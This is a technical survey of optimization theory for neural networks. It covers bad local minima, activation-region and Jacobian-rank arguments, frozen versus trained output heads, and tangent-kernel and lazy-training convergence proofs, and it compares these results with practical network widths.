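Nurisso and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units on 8,000 examples of the function −(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. An accurate fit needs at least one negative head weight. When both head weights started positive and both units had q = 0.1, the fit remained poor. When one unit had q = −0.1 instead, its head weight changed sign and the network learned the function.

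They also trained networks with two to nine hidden units to classify breast cancer data, using 100 random starts for each setting. The average test loss was lower when more units had negative q, and it depended on the number of these units rather than their share of the hidden layer.

Common random initializations make positive q rare in wide networks. Under the Kaiming scheme, for example, the squared length of a unit's incoming weights is about 2, while its squared head weight averages 2/m. The conservation law is exact only for gradient flow, and large steps, Adam and weight decay all break it. In deeper networks, each hidden unit still has a conserved quantity under gradient flow, but the count of pieces no longer applies because a weight between two hidden layers belongs to two units. The obstruction is therefore unlikely to matter much for most deep networks trained in practice.

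### A convergence proof with both layers trained

*When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers can reach zero loss even though the landscape has many bad critical points. The inputs have d independent, normally distributed entries, and the target is a linear function a·x. Two hidden units can represent it exactly because a·x = max(0, a·x) − max(0, −a·x).

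Their first theorem describes the population loss, the expected error over all possible inputs, when the head weights have opposite signs. Apart from the global minima, every critical point is a saddle at which both units point along a or both point along −a. At these saddles, the network is correct on half the inputs and outputs zero on the other half. The saddles are non-strict, meaning they have no direction of downward curvature. On a finite dataset, the same points are bad local minima, because the output stays zero on those examples after any small enough change to the weights.

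Their convergence theorem shows that gradient descent avoids these points under the following conditions:

- The number of examples is at least a constant times d.
- The starting weights are small, and the hidden weights are normally distributed.
- The two head weights start with opposite signs and about the same size as the hidden weight vectors.
- The step size is small.

The product of each unit's head and hidden weights then converges to a or −a, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows. The hidden weights first turn towards these directions, then both layers grow, and finally the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The theorem covers ordinary gradient descent, which reuses the same examples at every step.

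The proof of this result tracks the path of gradient descent, so the result is a version of the claim that training succeeds from a typical start. It does not depend on a full-rank Jacobian, because two hidden units give a rank of at most 2d and the theorem also covers datasets with more than 2d examples.

The proof covers only two hidden units and a linear target, and it fixes the signs of the head weights in advance. In experiments with two units and ordinary random starts, Tinaz and colleagues found that training got stuck only when both head weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. With more units, the chance that all the signs agree falls quickly, and training usually reached a global minimum. In a run with four units, no single unit pointed along a or −a, but the sum of the units with the same head sign did.

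### How the head affects the hidden layer

Many theorems assume a frozen head because training both layers together is harder to analyze. In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) test how much freezing the head matters for one property of training. Their two-layer theorem shows that when the head is frozen, the hidden weights move mainly within a low-dimensional subspace determined by the starting weights and the first gradient.

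The test network had 64 inputs, 72 hidden units and four outputs. After a rotation, a block of 16 by 8 entries accounted for almost all of the change in the 72 by 64 matrix of hidden weights. Training the head as well gave a nearly identical result. This supports freezing the head to study how the hidden layer moves, but the experiment did not compare bad minima in the two cases. The network also used smooth activations, and in a separate comparison of four-layer networks, the low-dimensional pattern was much less clear with ReLUs.

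If the head learns r times as fast as the hidden layer, the derivation above shows that the conserved quantity is v² − r|w|² instead of q. A faster head therefore makes a head weight's sign less likely to be stuck. In the limit of an infinitely fast head, the head weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, and the length of each unit's hidden weight vector stays constant.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study this limit in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. A teacher network with m + 1 hidden units generates the labels. The student starts with m of these units already learned, plus one tiny, randomly oriented unit. Because a unit turns at a rate inversely proportional to the squared length of its hidden weights, the tiny unit learns the missing feature before the others move noticeably. Meanwhile, the head weights of the known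 units keep adjusting to compensate for the missing feature.

The number of examples required is proportional to d and does not depend on m. That many examples are not enough from a random start. The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, the teacher units are orthogonal, and the best head is unique throughout training. It shows that how fast the head trains can determine which solution training finds, but only from a start that already contains most of the answer.

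### Image classifiers with a fixed final layer

In deep networks, the output head is usually a classifier that turns the last hidden features into one score per class. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) replaced its weights with a fixed random matrix with orthogonal columns. They normalized the features to length 1 and still trained one bias per class and a single scale factor for all the scores.

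| Network | Dataset | Accuracy, trained head | Accuracy, fixed head | Share of weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% | 0.07% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% | 4.2% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% | 8.01% |
| DenseNet169 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% | 11.76% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% | 52.56% |

These accuracies are for validation images, which the networks did not train on. The ShuffleNet result is the most informative because fixing the head reduces the number of trained weights by more than half. The remaining 0.86 million trained weights are fewer than the 1.2 million training images, yet accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

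Later experiments fixed the head as a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF), a set of equally long vectors, one per class, with the same angle between every pair (about 96 degrees for ten classes). When an image classifier continues training after it fits the training data, its head tends towards this arrangement, a phenomenon called neural collapse. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports that networks with a fixed ETF head matched the training and test accuracy of fully trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 network reached about 95 percent test accuracy. *Leveraging Intermediate Neural Collapse with Simplex ETFs for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the idea from the final layer to all layers after the point where the classes are well separated.

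The 2021 paper also proves that the loss with weight decay has no bad local minima and that every saddle point has a direction of downward curvature. But the proof treats the last hidden features as free variables that training can adjust directly, so it leaves out the hidden layers, where a deep network could get stuck.

A fixed ETF head does not necessarily make training easier, because the hidden layers still have to align the features with whichever ETF the experimenter chose (*Guiding Neural Collapse*, Markou, Ajanthan and Gould, 2024). Markou and colleagues reset the head during training to the ETF closest to the current features, and their networks converged faster than those with either a fixed or an ordinarily trained head.

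### Language models

A language model's head has one output per vocabulary token, usually far more than the number of hidden features. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) notes that a perfect simplex ETF can have at most one more class than there are features. The ETF experiments therefore do not apply directly to language models.

Hoffer and colleagues tried fixed weights in a small recurrent language model trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Random orthogonal weights gave poor results. When they used pretrained word vectors as both the fixed input table and the fixed head, perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next word, rose from 74.1 to 81.2. Since they fixed both layers, the result does not isolate the effect of fixing the head.

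More recent experiments are also only partial tests of a frozen head. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) trains a tiny decoder around GPT-2's frozen input table and head, because training the input table as well led to rapid overfitting. These weights already encode what GPT-2 learned about words. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) freezes the input table of a model with about 1.7 billion weights but trains the whole head.

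The clearest recent evidence that training the head matters comes from a dispute about how it passes gradients back. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, find that 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's norm at the token scores never reaches the hidden layers. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, replies that this part of the gradient still trains the head. In a four-layer model with 32 hidden features, removing it from the head's update raised the validation loss by 0.63, from 2.26 to 2.89. Restricting the gradient that reaches the hidden layers to 4 of its 32 directions raised the loss by only 0.20. The head still received part of its update, so the experiment does not measure how much freezing it completely would raise the loss. The model was also very small, and the comparison used only three random starts.

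### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal landscapes

Accuracy describes only the point where a training run ends. Two landscapes with very different numbers of bad minima can lead to the same accuracy if training avoids those minima in both. Runs on the same landscape can also end differently. In the two-unit network with targets −1 and 2, the two starts compute the same function, but only one leads to an exact fit.

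Accuracy on new images is also a poor measure of training loss. On CIFAR-10, Hoffer and colleagues found considerably higher training error with the fixed head, although validation accuracy was about the same. They suspect that a network with normalized features can no longer fit a difficult image by making its features larger. The matching training accuracies in the ETF experiments are stronger evidence that gradient descent can fit image data with a frozen head, but they concern only the paths it took in those runs.

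## Extending the region count to deep networks

In Theorem 14, Karhadkar and colleagues extend the region count to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. The extension requires the last hidden layer to have more units than there are training examples, whereas the two-layer count requires only about n/d units.

### Theorem 14 and its proof

The network has L − 1 hidden layers without biases, and training changes the weights of all of them. A fixed vector v without zero entries combines the last hidden layer into a single output. The inputs must differ from one another, but the theorem makes no other assumption about the data. For a chosen ε, it requires:

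- n plus a constant times log(1/ε) units in the last hidden layer,
- at least a constant times log(n/(εL)) units in every earlier hidden layer.

An activation pattern now consists of one table of zeros and ones per hidden layer. For at least a fraction 1 − ε of these patterns, the Jacobian has rank n everywhere in the corresponding region. The full-rank lemma then implies that the region contains no bad local minimum.

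The proof actually gives log(nL/ε) for the earlier layers, because the layers' failure probabilities add up. The difference is small in practice. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, four hidden layers and ε = 0.01, the first three layers need 42 units each.

The proof takes derivatives only with respect to the last hidden layer. Let zⱼ be the output of the layer before it on example j. The last hidden layer and the frozen head then form a two-layer network with inputs z₁ to zₙ. Each Jacobian row has the same blocks as in the two-layer case, with zⱼ in place of xⱼ.

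Suppose the columns of the last layer's table are linearly independent, and the rows of the derivative matrix, weighted by some coefficients λⱼ, sum to zero. Then for each coordinate k, the table's columns weighted by λⱼzⱼₖ also sum to zero, so every λⱼzⱼₖ is zero. If no zⱼ is the zero vector, every λⱼ must be zero, so the rows of the derivative matrix are independent. The derivatives for the other layers only add columns to this matrix, which cannot lower its rank. A random table with slightly more than n rows almost always has n independent columns, by the same result on coin-flip matrices that the two-layer count uses.

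The argument needs the earlier layers only to ensure that no zⱼ is zero. This holds inside a region because every unit receives a strictly positive or strictly negative sum. The earlier layers therefore don't need logarithmic width, which is assumed so that no two examples share an on/off pattern in those layers and their outputs stay different. The argument would also work if training left those layers unchanged.

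The two-layer proof needs only n/d units because the result can be proved for one convenient dataset and then extended to almost every other. In a deep network, the earlier layers determine the vectors zⱼ, so they cannot be chosen this way, and the proof relies on the table alone. A bound based on the number of weights would allow far narrower layers. For example, two successive layers of 224 units have 50,176 weights between them, which is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

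Depth also makes the loss within a region non-convex, because the outputs there contain products of weights from different layers. Karhadkar and colleagues do not prove a deep-network version of their result on regions with zero-loss solutions, so a region that passes the rank test may contain no minimum.

### Patterns that no deep network can produce

Like the two-layer count, Theorem 14 counts tables that no weights can produce. In the CIFAR-10 example, each unit in the last hidden layer divides 50,000 vectors by a plane through the origin in 42 dimensions. With the earlier layers fixed, a unit can produce at most about 2⁴⁷⁶ of the 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. Changing the earlier layers changes which patterns are possible, but those layers have only about 130,000 weights, far too few for the 50,000 units to produce more than a tiny fraction of the tables. The 1 percent of exceptions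 can therefore include every region that exists.

For some datasets, they include every region. Suppose a dataset contains an image and a copy with every pixel value doubled. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output, whatever the weights. The Jacobian rows for the two images are therefore always proportional, so the rank is below n everywhere. Theorem 14 still applies because the two inputs differ, but no weights can produce any of the patterns that pass its test.

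The count does cover real regions in one case, when the second-to-last hidden layer also has at least n units and its outputs on the n examples are linearly independent. Every pattern is then possible in the last hidden layer, and all but a fraction ε of them give full rank. However, a linear model on the second-to-last hidden layer's outputs could already fit the data exactly.

Measuring regions by volume would avoid impossible patterns, but the volume results of Karhadkar and colleagues cover only one hidden layer. Part of their proof carries over. If the earlier layers are fixed and the last hidden layer has normally distributed weights, a width of

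(8/γ²) log(1/ε) + 2n/γ

gives full rank with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Here γ measures the anticoncentration of the vectors zⱼ instead of the original inputs. A volume theorem for deep networks would also need a lower bound on this γ, and depth tends to reduce it. In a very wide layer with normally distributed random weights, two inputs at right angles produce outputs about 71 degrees apart. A second such layer reduces the angle to about 60 degrees, and a smaller angle lowers the upper limit on γ.

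### How many patterns deep networks use

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) fix the weights and count the on/off patterns that occur as the input varies, whereas Theorem 14 fixes the data and varies the weights. The two counts are connected because two examples with the same pattern in the last hidden layer give that layer's table two equal columns. A network can therefore pass the test in Theorem 14 only if every pair of examples is separated by a boundary where some unit in that layer switches on or off.

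The largest possible number of patterns grows exponentially with depth, but Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number does not. For a network with d inputs and N ≥ d units, the average number per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!, where the constant T depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. A unit can create many boundaries along a line only if its input crosses its threshold many times, which requires large or carefully coordinated gradients. Random weights rarely produce such gradients.

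A network with three hidden layers of 32 units has 2⁹⁶ conceivable activation patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The predicted number is about 96 along a line and 4,608 in a plane, and the numbers measured at the start of training were close to these. Hanin and Rolnick then trained such networks on MNIST with some labels randomized, and on random points in a plane with random labels. The number of patterns rose slightly as the networks memorized more, but stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value.

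For data on a line, these counts suggest that the width in Theorem 14 is too small for typical weights. If the last hidden layer has n units and each contributes about one boundary, there are about n boundaries for the n − 1 gaps between neighbouring examples. If the boundaries fall at random, about 37 percent of the gaps contain none. Putting at least one boundary in every gap takes roughly n log n units, as in the one-dimensional theorem for two layers. The Jacobian could still have full rank even if some gaps are empty, because the vectors zⱼ differ and the other layers also contribute, but Theorem 14 would not prove it.

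The bound rules out little when inputs are high-dimensional. For 96 units and the 784 inputs of MNIST, it allows all 2⁹⁶ patterns. Hanin and Rolnick's counts therefore cast doubt on the guarantee for lines and planes, but don't show whether it holds for whole images.

### One layer wider than the dataset

Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, avoid counting patterns, but their result also requires a hidden layer with more units than examples. This can be any hidden layer, as long as no later layer is wider than the one before it. Training changes every layer, including the head. The activation function must be strictly increasing and analytic (equal to a power series near every point). Sigmoid and tanh qualify, but ReLU does not.

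The key lemma assumes that the matrix of the wide layer's outputs on the n examples, with a column of ones appended for the bias, has rank n. If the gradient for the next layer's weights and biases is zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to each unit's input in that layer must then be zero on every example. Since the activation has a positive slope everywhere and the later weight matrices have full column rank, the same holds in each following layer, including the output layer, so every error is zero. The argument fails for ReLUs because an inactive unit has zero slope, so the derivative with respect to its input can be zero even when the output is wrong.

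Nguyen and Hein conclude that almost all local minima are global, because the rank conditions fail only on a set of weights with zero volume. This does not rule out bad local minima, because the set of critical points usually has zero volume too, and all the bad ones could lie in the exceptional set. For linearly independent inputs, they conjecture that the exceptional set contains no bad minima, but they could not prove it.

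Li, Ding and Sun prove in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (2020) that the landscape has no bad basins if the last hidden layer has at least n units. The result holds for any continuous activation and any convex loss, with every layer trained. A basin is a closed and bounded set of weights where every sufficiently small step out raises the loss, so flat bad minima can still exist.

The proof starts with a class of analytic activations. An arbitrarily small change to the weights can make the last hidden layer's outputs on the n examples linearly independent, and adjusting the head alone then lowers the loss steadily towards its lowest value. Other continuous activations are limits of functions in this class, and taking the limit does not introduce bad basins. Li and colleagues also show that n − 1 units are not always enough. For any n distinct one-dimensional inputs, they construct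 labels and a two-layer network of that width with a strict bad local minimum.

The theorem adds nothing for ReLU networks, because they have no basins at any width. Each unit has a scaling symmetry, so a basin would have to contain arbitrarily large weights and could not be bounded. ReLU networks do have flat bad minima at every width. If the inputs are images without negative pixel values, making every first-layer weight negative turns off all the units in that layer, and no small change to the weights then affects the output.

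Nguyen and Hein present their work as a generalization of the flawed 1995 theorem on wide two-layer sigmoid networks. Li and colleagues note that nobody managed to extend the theorem's claim to deep networks for decades. The simplest explanation is that the claim is false even for two layers. The 1995 proof did establish that, after a tiny perturbation, there is a path along which the loss strictly decreases. Li and colleagues extend this result to networks of any depth for their class of analytic activations.

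### Results for narrower layers

For smooth activations, much narrower layers are enough. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) proves that the Jacobian has full rank at typical random weights once the number of weights exceeds n by logarithmic factors, which allows layers of about √n units.

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, require every hidden layer to have a width of about n log²n, times a factor that is larger when the inputs are hard to tell apart. In return, the probability of failure falls exponentially with the width. This lets them also control the Jacobian during noisy training, although their convergence theorem requires even wider layers.

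Both results concern random weights, so impossible patterns do not affect them. For an analytic activation such as tanh, full rank at one setting of the weights implies full rank at almost every other. This is because the determinant of each n × n submatrix of the Jacobian is an analytic function of the weights, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. In a ReLU network, full rank in one region does not imply full rank in another.

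*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives the most general result for deep ReLU networks. It covers networks with biases and at least two units in the input layer and every hidden layer. The largest Jacobian rank over all weights and all finite datasets is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has a scaling symmetry. For a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and one output, the largest rank is 27,169. Full rank is therefore possible for some dataset of 27,169 examples, even though each hidden layer has only 32 units. The theorem does not show how common the regions with full rank are, or whether they exist for a particular dataset.

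Other recent work does not reduce the required width. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, construct zero-loss solutions for deep networks, but the input and every hidden layer must have more than n dimensions. They also warn that depth can slow training, because the gradient contains a product of slopes from successive layers, and this product can become very small.

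*Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the error at local optima for any number of examples, but the bounds do not guarantee zero loss. The paper describes earlier work as showing that all local minima are global once weights outnumber examples. None of the theorems above proves this, and ReLU networks with every unit turned off are counterexamples.

### The required width for ImageNet

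ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. The table gives the required width for a dataset of this size, with unknown constants set to 1.

| Result | Activation | Required width | For ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karhadkar and colleagues, Theorem 14 | ReLU | Slightly more than n in the last hidden layer | 1.28 million |
| Nguyen and Hein | Analytic, increasing | More than n in one hidden layer | 1.28 million |
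| Li and colleagues | Any continuous | n in the last hidden layer | 1.28 million |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Smooth, bounded | About n log²n in every hidden layer | 250 million |
| *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* | Smooth | About √n, up to logarithms | 1,100 |

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, passes 2,048 features to its output head. Its last hidden layer would have to be about 625 times wider to satisfy Theorem 14. A fully connected layer that wide, with the 2,048 features as input, would have 2.6 billion weights, about 100 times as many as all of ResNet-50.

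Li and colleagues consider a layer with n units fairly close to practice, because the widest layers of the VGG and Inception classifiers have 3 million and 1.3 million units. But these are convolutional layers, which apply the same set of weights at every position in the image. The first layer of VGG has about 3.2 million units but only 1,792 weights and biases, so its units cannot change independently, unlike those in the fully connected networks of the theorems. Nguyen and Hein cite networks with 10,000 hidden units for 50,000 examples and 400,000 hidden units for 1.1 million examples, which are too narrow for their theorem.

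The square-root width looks practical only for a network with one output, where a Jacobian of rank n is enough. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs per image, so a full-rank Jacobian would need 1.28 billion independent rows. ResNet-50 has too few weights for that, about 25.6 million, or a fiftieth of the number of rows. Yet an Inception network of similar size reached 95 percent training accuracy on random ImageNet labels, so a network can classify nearly all its training images correctly without a full-rank Jacobian.

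## Convergence proofs for very wide networks

A full-rank Jacobian at the starting weights does not guarantee that training succeeds, because gradient descent may move to weights where the rank is lower. But in a wide enough network, the outputs can reach their targets before any hidden unit's weights have moved far. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) use this in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* to prove that gradient descent from a random start reaches zero training loss with high probability. They use the same setting as the two-layer region counts, with a frozen head and squared loss.

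### The kernel matrix that sets the speed

The network's output is the usual weighted sum over m hidden units, divided by √m. Each head weight is 1 or −1 at random. The hidden weights start as independent normal random numbers, and every input has length 1. Let e be the vector of the n errors and J the Jacobian. Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rate −Jᵀe. The outputs change at J times that rate, so

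de/dt = −JJᵀe = −He.

The n × n matrix H = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of hidden units that are on for both. The squared length of e changes at the rate −2eᵀHe, which is at most −2λ|e|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. The loss therefore falls exponentially as long as λ stays above some positive number. λ is positive exactly when the Jacobian J has rank n, so it measures how far J is from losing full rank.

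As the width grows, H at a random start approaches a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ₀, is positive if no two inputs are parallel. It reaches its largest possible value, ½, when all the inputs are at right angles to each other, and is at most 0.003 if any two are one degree apart.

### Why the kernel barely changes

H depends on the weights only through the activation pattern. A unit can switch on or off for an example only if its initial w·x was closer to zero than the distance the unit's weights have moved, and few units start that close when the distance is small. Du and colleagues show that if no unit's weights move further than about λ₀/n², λ stays above λ₀/2 because few entries of the pattern change.

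Large width keeps each unit's weights within that distance. The weights change at a speed of at most √n|e|/√m. Since |e| shrinks exponentially, the total distance they move is at most a constant times √n|e(0)|/(λ₀√m), where e(0) is the error vector at the start. The outputs can still change a lot, because the small movements of many units add up.

The argument looks circular, since the small movement depends on the eigenvalue bound and the eigenvalue bound on the small movement. To resolve this, consider the first moment at which a unit exceeds the permitted distance. Until then the eigenvalue bound held, so the unit cannot have moved that far, and no such moment exists. At the start |e(0)| is about √n, so the condition is

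n/(λ₀√m) < λ₀/n², or m > n⁶/λ₀⁴,

up to constants and a factor that depends on the permitted failure probability. The same width is enough for gradient descent with a step size of about λ₀/n². Gradient flow on both layers needs only an extra logarithmic factor.

With the constants set to 1, 100 inputs at right angles to each other require 16 trillion hidden units. About 300 units were enough for a full-rank Jacobian at the start, so nearly all of this width is for controlling what happens during training. If two of the inputs are one degree apart, the required width is almost a billion times larger.

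In experiments with 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions and random labels, wider networks trained faster, fewer of their on/off values changed, and the largest movement of any unit was smaller. These results match the proof, but the inputs were linearly independent, so linear regression could also have fitted the labels. Liu's finding that gradient descent soon leaves its starting region is consistent with the proof, which allows the on/off pattern to change as long as most entries stay the same.

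### The width that deep networks need

Two groups extended the argument to deep networks at about the same time. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, train every layer but replace the ReLU with a smooth activation. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, keep the ReLU and leave the first and last layers at their random starting values, but they note that the result extends to training all layers. Their theorems also cover SGD and, for cross-entropy, guarantee 100 percent training accuracy.

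For a fully connected network with L hidden layers, Du, Lee and colleagues require a width of n⁴/λ⁴ times a factor that grows exponentially with L, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the deep network's limiting kernel. The exponential factor appears because a small deviation in the first layer can grow by a constant factor in each later layer. In a residual network, skip connections add each layer's input to its output. If each layer contributes only a correction of order 1/L, the deviation grows by a total factor of about (1 + c/L)ᴸ, which never exceeds eᶜ. The required width is then about n⁴L², ignoring factors that depend on the data.

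Allen-Zhu and colleagues dispute that this shows an exponential advantage for ResNets, since their own bound for fully connected ReLU networks is polynomial in depth. They also object that λ depends on n and L, and that the other proof shows only that λ is positive.

They do not state the exponents in their own bound. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, put the required width at n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ for one output, where φ is the smallest distance between two inputs, and reduce it to n⁸L¹²/φ⁴. Consider 100 well-separated examples with φ = 1, a network with three hidden layers, and all constants and logarithms set to 1:

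| Result | Activation | Width of each hidden layer | For n = 100, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, Lee and colleagues | Smooth | n⁴/λ⁴, times an exponential in L | 10⁸, before the factors for λ and L |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | ReLU | n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ | 5 × 10⁵³ |
| Zou and Gu | ReLU | n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ | 5 × 10²¹ |

The last figure is 100⁸ × 3¹². Two successive layers of that width would have about 3 × 10⁴³ weights between them. Theorem 14 of Karhadkar and colleagues requires only slightly more than 100 units in the last hidden layer, but it doesn't describe how the weights change during training.

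These widths come from worst-case bounds, and nobody has shown that training needs them. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) proves convergence for deep networks whose total number of weights grows only linearly with n, up to a logarithmic factor. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) proves that a width that grows as a power of log n can be enough for two-layer ReLU networks with logistic loss. That proof uses a scaling property of two-layer networks that deep networks lack.

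In their proof for deep ReLU networks, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also show that the squared gradient is at least a positive multiple of the loss within a small distance of a random start. This neighbourhood therefore contains no bad local minima or saddle points. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training often moved beyond this distance, but the gradient remained large enough to lower the loss.

### The cost of staying near the start

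If the weights barely move during training, the hidden features barely change either. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. The network then behaves like its linear approximation at the starting weights, so training amounts to linear regression on features fixed by the random initialization.

"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" shows that lazy training, in which a model stays close to its linear approximation at initialization, comes from the model's scale and does not require a neural network. Take the model α(w² − 1), which starts at w = 1 with output 0 and has to reach the target 1. With α = 1, w must grow to 1.41, and the derivative of the output with respect to w grows by 41 percent. With α = 100, w only has to reach 1.005, and the derivative grows by half a percent. A larger α means w moves less, so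 the model stays closer to linear during training.

For two-layer networks whose output is a(m) times a sum over m random units, Chizat and colleagues bound the departure from linear behaviour by a multiple of

1/√m + 1/(m·a(m)).

The convergence proof scales the network's output by 1/√m, where m is the width. As m grows, this scaling makes training lazy, meaning that the features barely change. With a factor of 1/m, known as the mean-field scaling, the features can keep changing even in very wide networks. Starting with larger weights also makes training lazy, provided the initial output stays bounded.

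The guarantee that lazy training reaches a global minimum with zero loss requires the Jacobian to have full rank at initialization. When a model has too few weights to fit every example, lazy training still converges, but in general only to a local minimum.

Lazy training can also reduce accuracy on new data. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks on labels generated by a teacher network with three hidden units. Both small and large starting weights led to nearly zero training loss, but only the networks with small starting weights learned the teacher's features. Error on new inputs rose with the size of the starting weights. Convolutional image classifiers also performed worse as they became lazy, and the lazy ones did no better than some classical linear methods. These results do not contradict the convergence theorems, which concern training loss, but they suggest that successful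 networks reach low loss in a different way from the one the proofs describe.

### Does the kernel stay constant in practice?

The theory predicts that a network's tangent kernels before and after training become more alike as the width grows. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by computing both kernels on 25 random CIFAR-10 images. They used fully connected networks with two and four layers, a simple convolutional network and a Wide ResNet, each at many widths.

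In the convolutional networks, the raw change in the kernel was large and grew with width, but most of it was a uniform rescaling, which has the same effect as a different step size. The correlation between the kernels before and after training ignores rescaling, and by this measure the kernel hardly changed in the wide convolutional networks. The correlation also rose with width in most of the fully connected networks, although it dropped at the largest widths, perhaps because those networks were hard to train.

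In Wide ResNets, by contrast, the correlation fell as the networks became wider. The average change in the weights stayed nearly constant, whereas it shrank with width in the simpler networks. The fall in correlation depended on having both skip connections and batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input using its mean and spread over the current batch. When Goldblum and colleagues removed either one, the correlation stayed almost constant across widths instead of rising as the theory predicts.

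This experiment does not contradict the ResNet theorem of Du, Lee and colleagues, because the theorem covers neither batch normalization nor networks this narrow. But the Wide ResNets trained well even though their kernels changed, so a stable kernel is not necessary for good training. Goldblum and colleagues still consider it promising to analyze the path that training takes, since such an analysis can hold even though they found bad minima elsewhere in the landscape.

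### Deep networks that learn features

When a network's features change during training, its kernel changes too, and a convergence proof has to control that change. According to *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026), a general theory "remains elusive" for finite nonlinear networks if it must work from any initialization without lazy scaling or special structure. Recent theorems for deep networks each avoid part of this problem.

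One approach is to change how the starting weights and step sizes depend on width. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) explains that as a network gets wider under standard scaling, it needs smaller steps to remain stable, and its features eventually stop moving during training. Mean-field scaling avoids this in two-layer networks, but it makes the features and gradients collapse to zero in networks with more than about four layers. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, makes the features in every layer change by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as the width grows. For SGD on a network of width m, μP gives the starting head weights a typical size of 1/m instead of 1/√m and keeps the step size in the middle layers independent of width.

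Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, study fully connected networks of any depth under μP, in the infinite-width limit. They prove that the features of different training examples remain linearly independent in every layer after any number of training steps, even though the features change substantially. If the weights stop changing, all the errors must therefore be zero, for the same reason as in a two-layer network with a trained head and independent features. To prove independence, they track the new randomness that each layer's starting weights contribute at each step and show that the earlier steps cannot cancel it.

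The theorem does not show that training converges. Its corollary assumes that the weights stop changing after a finite number of steps, but gradient descent usually approaches a limit without reaching it. Features that are independent at every step can still become dependent in the limit. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, does not specify a finite width that is sufficient, and requires smooth activations such as tanh or SiLU.

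Chen and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 8 to 4,096 units. Under μP, the features still changed during training at large widths and remained diverse, while under standard scaling they stayed close to their starting values. ReLU networks also learned features under μP, although the theorem does not cover them. However, each network was trained on only ten images, so even the moderately wide ones had far more units than examples.

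*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) proves convergence at finite widths for networks including transformers, convolutional networks and residual networks. The proof requires analytic activations, squared-error loss, and one hidden layer with more than n·d units, where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of both the inputs and the outputs. For CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million units, far fewer than the ReLU proofs require but still far more than networks have in practice.

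Wang lets the kernel change and shows only that its smallest eigenvalue μ remains positive at every step, for almost every start. With the loss averaged over examples, this gives

loss ≤ n × (squared gradient length)/(2μ).

Gradient descent provably reaches a point where the gradient is as small as desired. But μ has no fixed lower bound and can shrink during training, so a small gradient does not guarantee a small loss. Wang also proves that every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, except possibly in a set of zero volume. Training could still converge to a point in that set that is not a global minimum, as it could under Nguyen and Hein's theorem.

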